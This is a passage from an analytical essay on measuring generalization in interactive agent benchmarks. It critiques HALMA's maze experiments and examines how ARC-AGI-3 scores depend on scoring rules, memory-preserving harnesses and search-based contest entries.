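The memory agent's results look stable partly because it reached the goal in only 57 per cent of trials in mazes it had practised on, so its success rate had much less room to fall than the plain agent's. The combined agent's lead is also less certain than it looks, because it has no scores on AfT-3 and AfT-4, the two tests on which the memory agent did best.

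Memory can also raise scores without improving an agent's grasp of numbers. It may help an agent recover from dead ends, and it can keep the agent from repeating a mistake. A failed move leaves the panel unchanged, so an agent with no memory and no randomness in its choices will repeat that move until the trial ends. If it makes four good moves, misjudges the fifth panel and repeats that error up to the limit of 200 moves, its valid-move ratio is 2 per cent, although it judged four of the five panels correctly. An agent with memory can try something else. However, the combined agent had the lowest valid-move ratio of the four agents on the random split, at 62 per cent, so memory doesn't guarantee that an agent will use it this way.

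### A strategy that compares no digits

An agent that always moves one square at a time never has to compare two digits or add two actions. If it also followed the hints, and otherwise headed towards the goal in whichever direction was open, it would reach the goal in every trial and beat nearly all of the scores on the generated tests.

In the example maze from the description of the game, this agent would need nine moves in each of its ten trials. The oracle agent chooses seven moves in the first trial and four in each later one, so the one-square agent's efficiency ratio would be

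$$\frac{1}{10}\left(\frac{7}{9} + 9 \times \frac{4}{9}\right) \approx 48\%$$

Of the 26 generated-test results in the table, only the memory agent's 52 per cent on AfT-3 is higher. Mazes with longer corridors would lower the one-square agent's figure, because the oracle could cover more ground in each move, but the agent would still reach the goal every time.

An inability to compare numbers therefore can't by itself explain why the agents failed to reach the goal. They had apparently learned habits tied to the panels they had seen, rather than a general rule simple enough to work without arithmetic. An agent that always reached the goal at about half the oracle's efficiency would not have shown any understanding of numbers either.

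### Training on more mazes

Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300, 500 and 1,000 training mazes, using the four agents that received labels. They merged the generated tests into one score for each measure. Goal-reaching rose from 30–60 per cent with 100 mazes to about 80 per cent, while efficiency reached only about 50 per cent at best. These figures are close to those for the one-square strategy, so the agents may have become more reliable at reaching the goal by slow routes without learning to compare distances.

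From 300 mazes onwards, the differences between the four designs disappeared. So if memory and attention help in HALMA, they help an agent learn from very little experience, and the advantage is gone once the agent has three times as much.

The plain agent's valid-move ratio rose to about 90 per cent on the random split with 1,000 mazes, but Xie and colleagues found no clear trend for any agent on the generated tests. They suggest that the agents had trouble with how actions add up, or with large digits, which remain rare however many mazes there are.

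Larger training sets also leave fewer digit pairs for the generated tests, and because the tests are merged, readers can't tell which ones could still be built. It is unclear from the description of this experiment whether training still lasted 2,000 episodes. If it did, each of the 1,000 mazes got an average of two episodes instead of 20, and the improvement came from variety despite much less practice in each maze.

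### Shorter moves and a fairer comparison

The results for agents with labels come from the hardest version of the game, in which a move can combine five basic actions. The published results for the visual agents come from the easiest version, in which a move is a single action of at most three squares. Comparing the scores therefore cannot separate the effect of reading images from the effect of the longer moves.

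A second experiment allows a fairer comparison because Xie and colleagues ran both kinds of agent with the same maximum move lengths of one, three and five. Every measure generally got worse as the maximum rose, and efficiency on the generated tests had already dropped significantly at three. They give these results only as charts, but they say that with single actions, the labelled agents with memory or attention generalized well on both the random split and the generated tests. The visual agents, also limited to single actions, scored zero on the generated tests. The gap between labels and images is therefore wider at equal move length than it appears in the main results.

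The visual agents struggled with the longest moves even during training, so results on those moves don't allow a useful comparison of how well learning transfers.

The version that allows a fair test of perception is a poor test of concepts. With single actions, if a corridor has a crossing at three squares and a wall at five, an agent that always jumps three squares will stop exactly at the crossing without comparing the two distances. It also has little need to know how actions add up. Xie and colleagues say that affordance is interesting only when the set of possible moves is large and highly structured. With these agents, HALMA could give perception a fair test or make the arithmetic matter, but not both at once.

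### Failing perceptual tests with perfect perception

The semantic tests, ST-1 and ST-2, are meant to measure perceptual generalization but come closer to measuring conceptual generalization. With the correct labels, an agent has nothing left to recognize and only the combination is new, yet the plain agent still failed three quarters of its ST-2 trials when it had them.

The scores don't follow the proposed order of the levels, either. If each level builds on the one below, an agent should find the semantic tests easiest, the affordance tests harder and the analogy test at least as hard again. These are the average goal-reaching rates, in per cent:

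| Tests | Plain | Memory | Attention | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | 40.0 | 56.7 | 42.5 | 72.5 |
| Affordance | 20.0 | 72.9 | 38.8 | 65.0 |
| Analogy | 35.0 | 48.3 | 41.7 | 41.7 |

Only the combined agent's scores fall in the expected order, and its affordance average excludes the two tests it didn't take. The memory agent did best on the affordance tests. It scored 60 per cent on AfT-1 and 100 per cent on AfT-3, even though AfT-3 requires the same inference as AfT-1 and then a transfer to a new colour.

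The format of the labels may explain part of this. Xie and colleagues describe the labelled input as a grid with 11 rows and 19 columns. Each row represents one item, and a mark in one of the columns gives its value, from −9 to 9. Four rows give distances to crossings, four give distances to walls, two are for the goal and one is for the hint. The columns don't encode colour, so the agent must learn an item's direction from its row.

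If the rows are always in the same order, as this description implies, they also show which digit is the crossing and which is the wall. An agent looking at an image has to work out that the red 3 is the crossing because 3 is less than 5. An agent with labels could read the distance from the row for "crossing on the left" and jump that far without comparing the two digits, so the affordance and analogy tests would not test order.

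The labels also include zeros, which the image leaves out. An agent with labels receives a 0 when a wall is next to it, whereas a visual agent has to notice that a digit is missing. So the labels give an agent the results of perception, part of the reasoning that HALMA is meant to test, and a fact that a visual agent has to infer. A large gain from labels therefore can't be attributed to the visual agents' poor perception alone.

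In other respects, the labels give the agent less than they would give a person. A person who reads "red 3" and "green 3" knows that both are 3s. In the grid, they are marks in different rows, and the plain agent has separate connections for each row, so nothing in its design makes what it learns about one apply to the other. Its score of 25 per cent on ST-2 is therefore unsurprising. The attention agent processes every row with the same connections and scored 43 per cent. But the memory agent reads the grid the same way as the plain agent and scored 63 per cent, so sharing connections can't be the main reason for the differences in score.

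### Twenty zeros from images

The visual agents scored zero on all 20 generated tests they took. The convolutional agent without attention reached the goal in 76 per cent of trials in the training mazes and 8 per cent on the random split. Its valid-move ratio fell from 86 to 13 per cent, which is consistent with an agent hitting a wall and repeating the same move. It appears to have memorized the training panels almost completely.

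These zeros are good evidence that the agents couldn't cope with new panels, but they don't show which level failed. An agent that can't read the digits will fail the analogy test even if it could have grasped transitivity. If an agent scores zero on every test, a tester also can't tell which one was hardest for it. The classifier applied to SPACE's internal codes was more informative, because it tested for colour and digit separately from the agent's play.

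Xie and colleagues blame the SPACE agent's failed moves on its failure to recognize the digits. But the convolutional agent with attention had almost the same valid-move ratio on new mazes and reached the goal about four times as often, so failed moves alone can't explain why the SPACE agent played so badly.

### How much evidence stands behind each score

Xie and colleagues appear to say that they used about 150 mazes for each test, but the published scores suggest far fewer for the generated tests. They report each goal-reaching rate as the mean and standard deviation of three runs. For all 26 generated-test results from agents with labels, these figures fit three runs whose scores were multiples of five percentage points. For example, the plain agent's 55.00 ± 7.07 on ST-1 fits scores of 50, 50 and 65. With 150 mazes and up to ten trials in each, scores would rarely be multiples of five.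 Twenty trials per run would produce such scores, whether from two mazes with ten trials each or from 20 mazes with one.

If each result comes from 60 trials in total, a score near 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. The true margin is probably larger because trials in the same maze are not independent. The plain agent's 25 per cent on ST-2 is still clearly below the combined agent's 78 per cent. But the evidence is too weak to rank the combined agent above the memory agent on that test, or any of the four agents above another on the analogy test.

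Xie and colleagues add to the uncertainty by reporting only the best of each agent's five training runs, without saying which measure they used to choose it. If an agent's runs have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of five will on average be about 12 points above the mean. This selection also favours designs whose results vary a lot from run to run. The published standard deviations come from the three test runs, so they don't measure how much results vary between training runs.

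The memory agent's perfect score on AfT-3 shows how these problems combine. The agent reached the goal in only 57 per cent of trials in familiar mazes, yet it never failed in new ones that required an extra inference. The likely explanation is that its experience left few eligible digit pairs, and that the mazes built from them happened to suit its habits. The plain agent scored 7 per cent on AfT-3, but in mazes built from its own record, so the two agents did not take the same test.

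The deeper dead ends in the test mazes also make the scores harder to interpret. Walking to the end of an average dead end and back, one square at a time, wastes ten moves in the tests and only four in training, so an agent's efficiency can fall even if it reads, compares and explores as well as before. Xie and colleagues made the dead ends deeper to check whether agents had learned to use the hints, but the change affects every test. A drop from training to ST-2 therefore combines the effects of the new colour and the deeper dead ends.

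The HALMA paper doesn't make clear whether the random-split mazes also have the deeper dead ends. The plain agent reached the goal about as often on ST-1 as on the random split, but its efficiency was 20 per cent instead of 55. If only the ST-1 mazes have the deeper dead ends, longer detours could explain the lower efficiency even if the agent understood the panel equally well in both.

### Missing baselines and later use

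Xie and colleagues report no scores for random play, so it is hard to tell what a low goal-reaching rate means. A player who tries to move one square in a random one of the four directions each time needs $2n(n+1)$ moves on average to reach the goal on a path of $n$ squares without dead ends. For the nine-square path in the example maze, that is 180 moves, which is within the 200-move limit for a trial. Under the 500-move limit for an episode, the player would finish a little over two of its ten trials, a goal-reaching rate of more than 20 per cent. Dead ends would lower this figure, but without a measured baseline, nobody can say whether the plain agent's 25 per cent on ST-2 is better than chance.

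*Compositional Learning of Visually-Grounded Concepts Using Reinforcement* (2023) includes such a baseline. It tests whether agents can combine what they have learned about colours and shapes, and it reports scores for untrained agents as well as trained ones. Some of the trained agents did much better than the untrained ones but far worse than the best agent. HALMA's results can't show whether an agent that falls far short of the best still does better than an untrained one.

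HALMA has no published human scores either, although its aim is humanlike generalization. People can play a web version at *Humanlike Abstraction Learning Meets Affordance in Rapid Problem-Solving*, but their results would not be directly comparable with the agents'. It explains the rules and shows players the maze in their first episode. It also allows moves of up to three basic actions instead of five, and gives players three trials instead of ten. A fair human baseline would need players who, like the agents, had to discover what the colours mean from rewards and failed moves.

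Ma's thesis describes the HALMA paper as a submission to the machine learning conference ICLR 2021, and the paper appeared at one of the conference's workshops. Xie and colleagues promised to release the environment and the agents on publication, and on the project page they invite other researchers to take up the challenge. The page has the playable game but apparently no download of the training environment or the agents, and there is no sign of a release elsewhere.

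No later study appears to have run HALMA on newer agents, including the language and vision models of 2026. Kirk and colleagues list it in their survey, but they classify environments and don't test agents on them. Anyone running it now would probably have to rebuild the mazes and the test generator from the paper. They would also have to settle details the paper leaves open, such as how many times an agent must meet a digit pair before the tester counts it as known.

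## Why the levels are hard to isolate in current interactive tests

Xie and colleagues designed HALMA so that a tester could trace a bad move to its cause. ARC-AGI-3, the best-known interactive test of 2026, has the broader aim of testing whether a model can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person. It succeeds ARC's static puzzles. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, describes its design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The best score by a frontier model rose from 0.5 per cent in March to 100 per cent in December. Much of that rise came from better models, but part came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the games.

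### Games without instructions

Each turn, the player receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. A model learns from its prompt only that it is playing a game and should win. It has to discover what the keys do, which shape it controls and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy tutorial, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

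The foundation wanted the difficulty to lie in reasoning, so it tried to keep perception easy. Nothing moves until the player acts. The games contain no numbers, letters, pictures of real things or conventions such as green for "go". They assume only core knowledge, such as the ideas that objects persist and collide and that one shape can be inside another.

Models receive each frame as text, with a number for the colour of each cell, so they still have to group the cells into objects, as in the text version of ConceptARC. The foundation argues that perception wasn't what limited the models, because Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero on a variant of one game without a special harness and 97.1 per cent with one from Duke University. But that harness let the model run Python code on past frames, and the code may have picked out objects that the model couldn't find unaided. On another game the model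 scored zero both with and without the harness, which doesn't show why it failed.

Nobody has a full record of a frontier model's training data, so the foundation relies on novelty instead. It keeps 110 of its 135 games private. It also treats two games as too similar if one program could solve both with no more than half the code of two separate solutions combined. These measures make it unlikely that a private game was in the training data, but its appearance, rules, goal and layout are all new at once, so a failure is as hard to diagnose as one on a random split.

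### Efficiency measured against people

HALMA's efficiency ratio compares an agent with an oracle that already understands the task. ARC-AGI-3 compares it with people who are also seeing the game for the first time. Ten members of the public try each game, and the baseline for a level is the upper-median number of actions among those who finish it (third place if four or five finish). If the baseline for level $l$ is $h_l$ actions and the agent takes $a_l$, the agent's score for that level is

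$$S_l = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h_l}{a_l}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 therefore earns 1 per cent. The foundation squares the ratio because, without squaring, an agent that took twice as many actions as a person would still get half marks. The score for a whole game with $n$ levels, of which the agent completes the first $k$, is

$$E = \min\left(\frac{\sum_{l=1}^{k} l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l},\ \frac{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l\, S_l}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} l}\right)$$

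Later levels count for more, and the first term stops an agent from making up for unfinished levels by being very fast on the others. Here is an invented agent in a game with five levels, the number that the foundation uses in its own examples:

| Level | Baseline actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight | Score × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 8 | 1.3225 | 1 | 1.3225 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
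| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 3 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 5 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 5.0725, and dividing by 15 gives 33.8 per cent. Unlike a single total, the separate scores show that the trouble began on level 3, but they don't show whether the agent misread a new shape, misunderstood a new rule, pursued the wrong goal or planned an inefficient route.

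The agent's zero on level 5 is also ambiguous. To limit costs, the foundation stops a model after five times the human number of actions, so a model that was about to work out the rule gets the same score as one that never would have. The lost credit is small, because completing a level in that many actions earns only 4 per cent.

Fast play on some levels can also hide slow play on others. An agent that earned the maximum on levels 4 and 5 could take 39 per cent more actions than the baseline on each of the first three and still score 100 per cent for the game. A player does much of its discovering in the early levels, so excellent planning later can make up for mediocre exploration at the start.

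A score of 100 per cent is also well above what a typical person achieves. The foundation says people can solve every game, meaning that at least two of the ten testers finished each one. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would score 48 per cent on the public games.

### Four components and three levels

The foundation divides what it tests into four components. They overlap with Xie and colleagues' levels but don't match them:

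| Component | What the player has to do | Closest level | What doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Find out what the actions do | Algorithmic | The player must also notice what changed in the frame, which is perceptual |
| Modelling | Turn frames into rules that predict what happens next | Conceptual | The player must first decide which cells form an object |
| Goal-setting | Work out what counts as winning | None | HALMA shows the direction and distance to the goal |
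| Planning and execution | Choose a sequence of actions and correct it when necessary | Algorithmic | A surprise may mean that the rules were wrong, not the plan |

Goal-setting fits the three levels least well. HALMA rewards every step towards the goal, but an ARC-AGI-3 player may get no sign of success until it finishes a game level. Suppose the screen shows a small pattern in one corner and a larger block that the player can rotate. The goal might be to make the block match the pattern, which requires a judgement of equality, or to move something into the corner. A player that guesses the wrong goal can fail even if it has the right rules and carries out a perfect plan.

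The result resembles goal misgeneralization, but the cause is a bad guess about a new game, not a preference left over from training. A tester could check for this cause by stating the goal in a second run. The foundation uses the same prompt in every run, so its scores don't include that comparison.

### Failures that came from lost memory

In March, Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among the frontier models on the foundation's semi-private games, at 0.5 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July. OpenAI was still puzzled by the low score, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics and finished *Pokémon FireRed*. Much of the shortfall came from the official harness, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

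After every action, that harness discarded the model's private reasoning but let it see its past moves and some brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest messages when the history exceeded 175,000 characters. A frame has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the history could hold no more than 42 frames. One level of a public game takes a person about 50 actions, so a model could lose the start of such a level before finishing it.

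OpenAI turned on two settings it uses in its own products. Retained reasoning keeps the model's earlier thinking available, and compaction replaces the older part of a long history with a summary. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and its output fell to a sixth of what it had been. It also completed all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

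Memory loss can look like a failure at any of the three levels. Suppose a model works out that a certain key rotates a block, then forgets this. If it presses the key again to learn the key's effect, a tester may think it never grasped the relation or that it explores wastefully. If it forgets which shape it controls, it may seem unable to recognize the shape.

The experiment doesn't show which of these problems memory solved. OpenAI reports only a combined score for the two settings, and the retained reasoning contains the model's hypotheses and plans as well as its observations. Memory wasn't the only problem, since the model still scored far below 100 per cent on games that the foundation had made easier than the private ones.

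ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the model's September results on the semi-private games under two harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward notes that the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's reasoning and compacts long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
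|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | 98.6 | $26,098 | $17,332 |

Under the Standard harness, the model's score rose 24 points from medium to maximum effort. With its earlier reasoning preserved, the model did almost perfectly at medium effort. It therefore probably used at least some of the extra reasoning under the Standard harness to make up for lost memory, either by working things out again or by writing better notes. A tester who had only the Standard scores might conclude instead that inferring the rules took a great deal of reasoning. More effort might still help on harder games, which this test could not show because scores above 98 per cent left almost no room for improvement.

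The high scores are much easier to interpret than the low ones. A model that plays dozens of unfamiliar games this efficiently must be able to find the objects in the frames, infer the rules and the goal, and plan. The foundation also observed that GPT-6 Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the state. But because the frames arrive as text, the scores don't show how well the model would play from images.

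### Which harness is fair?

In March, the foundation held that official scores should involve no harness, meaning no tools and no software beyond a plain prompt and a way to send actions. It wanted to measure the model's intelligence, not the ingenuity of people who had studied the games. It had also hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, and found that success on familiar games didn't carry over to others.

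OpenAI objects that a plain setup is also a choice. It trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a harness that deletes that reasoning tests them under conditions they don't meet in normal use. OpenAI recommends relying on tests that use the same settings as its products.

François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted much of this. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he allows general settings open to every customer, but still rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that companies might then use different settings, which could make comparisons less equal, but thought this tolerable if they reported the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* explains the two harnesses beside the scores.

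If the aim is to compare a model with people, the Provider Adapter is the fairer choice. A human tester doesn't forget the reason for a move as soon as the move is over. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies under one set of rules, but the same rules can affect models very differently. The foundation's results of 4 December show this, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*:

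| Model | Standard (%) | Provider Adapter (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The two models with both scores are about 20 points apart under the Standard harness but only 2.5 points apart with an adapter, so no fixed correction for memory could convert one set of scores into the other.

These gaps have led some people to give the harness all the credit, which goes too far. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) does so in its title. The harness determines how much of its ability a model can use in a game, but similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3 per cent on easier games, so the difference between that model and GPT-6 Astra must come largely from the models themselves.

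A tester who wants to separate the levels learns more by running both harnesses than by choosing one. The difference in scores gives a rough estimate of how much lost memory lowers the model's score, much as supplying correct labels gives an estimate for perception. It has the same weakness as the perception estimate, because preserved reasoning may help with several abilities at once.

### Completing a level without understanding it

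A player can also make progress without grasping a game's rules or goal. In 2025 the foundation held a preview contest with three hidden games. The winner, from Tufa Labs, scored 12.58 per cent using a small network that predicted which actions would change the picture. Blind Squirrel came second with 6.71 per cent. It built a graph in which each point was a frame it had seen and each arrow was an action leading to the next frame. Such a graph lets a player avoid repeating actions whose results are already known. In the foundation's view, both entries explored as much of the game as possible to try to hit on a winning combination.

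The contest entry described in *Explore Before You Solve* (Liew, 2026) took search further. It tried sequences of actions offline, stored those that won and then replayed them. It scored 30 per cent on the public leaderboard, when frontier models were still far below that on the official one. The replay can look like efficient planning even if the program has no model of why the sequence works.

Liew also claims that trivial strategies work on all 25 public games, so the games cannot measure intelligent exploration. Liew counts ten games that can be beaten with a single blind action and eight that can be beaten by repeating one action 50 to 200 times. This seems to contradict the foundation's checks, which require that random play win a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

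The answer depends on what "reach" means. Liew doesn't define a solved game, but the numbers suggest it probably means completing one level, not the whole game. A single action can't complete six levels, and the games that took 50 to 200 presses have human totals of 350 to 1,843 actions. Liew's agent solved four of the 25 games and scored 0.2116, which is exactly four credits of 1.3225, the most a single level can earn, averaged over the 25 games. Under the official formula, completing only the first of six levels earns at most 1/21 of a game's score, so the same four wins would score less than 1 per cent overall.

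Some of the wins may not be real. Liew found that clicking without giving coordinates caused an error in the game software, which reported it as a win in 18 of the games. Liew says that the agent's results don't rely on this fault, but in all four runs that Liew examined of one supposed single-action game, the software logged an error just before the win. Liew also tried 200 random actions in each of the 25 games and won none of them. If ten games could really be won with one particular action out of seven, random play would have a 79 per cent chance of winning at least one of them on the first move.

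Any real wins don't necessarily conflict with the foundation's checks. The foundation allows tutorial levels to be won by luck, and random play wins the first level of one public game, ls20, once in 355 attempts. Random play is also a poor way to detect strategies that repeat one action. With four keys, it would press a particular key 50 times in a row about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. The foundation would need to test each key separately to rule out such strategies.

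Liew's criticism is therefore much stronger for the opening levels than for whole games. A player that finishes only a tutorial may have understood nothing, which is a good reason for the scoring formula to give that level little weight.

### Scoring the parts separately

Some interactive tests divide the task more cleanly. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced AutumnBench, which has 43 small grid worlds. The player first experiments in a world without rewards or a stated goal, then does one of three kinds of task: predicting hidden parts of a frame, planning how to reach a given state, or detecting that the rules have changed. Each world has one task of each kind, making 129 in all. Warrier and colleagues compared 517 people with three frontier models of the time, and the people did better.

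Players are told the goal in the planning task, so a failure there can't come from guessing the goal wrongly. If a player predicts well but plans badly in the same world, planning is the likely weakness. A player that fails all three tasks is harder to diagnose, because it may have explored badly or drawn the wrong conclusions from good exploration. Giving several players the same recording of someone else's exploration would help distinguish these cases.

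*lmgame-Bench* (2025) applies the substitution method to video games such as Sokoban and Tetris. Testers can add a perception module, which describes the screen in text, and a memory module, which records earlier play. Comparing a model's performance with neither module, either one, or both shows how much each contributes and whether one is useful without the other. But models have read about these famous games in training, so the test is much weaker evidence of whether they can discover unfamiliar rules.

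ARC-AGI-3 could support a similar division. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe a harness called Schema that separates state grounding (deciding which objects and properties the frame contains) from mechanism discovery (finding out how actions change them). The model writes the mechanism as a program, checks it against what has happened so far and uses it to plan. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Schema scored 95.35 per cent on the public games, compared with 13.33 per cent in the official setup. Some of the gain came from rerunning low-scoring games at a higher reasoning effort and keeping the better result.

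State grounding is close to perceptual generalization, and mechanism discovery is close to conceptual generalization. A tester with access to a game's code could compare the objects the model identified with the real ones, then give it the correct objects and see whether its program predicts the next frame. If the model's objects and predictions were both right and it still took too many actions, the tester could look for a mistaken goal or a bad plan.

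Other successful systems leave records that a tester could use. ARC Prize awarded its June milestone prize to Tufa Labs for a small language model that plays by writing and running Python code, and Tufa Labs later won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56 per cent. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a rival system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard. The system tests its ideas with short batches of actions and saves confirmed rules and rejected hypotheses in files, so they remain available when the model's context runs out.

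Those files resemble the knowledge base that HALMA's testers had to infer from an agent's valid moves, except that the agent writes down its conclusions itself. If the correct rule was in the file before the model failed a level, the model had probably already discovered the rule. It may still have failed to consult the file or apply the rule, so the tester would also need to check whether its next moves followed from what it had written.
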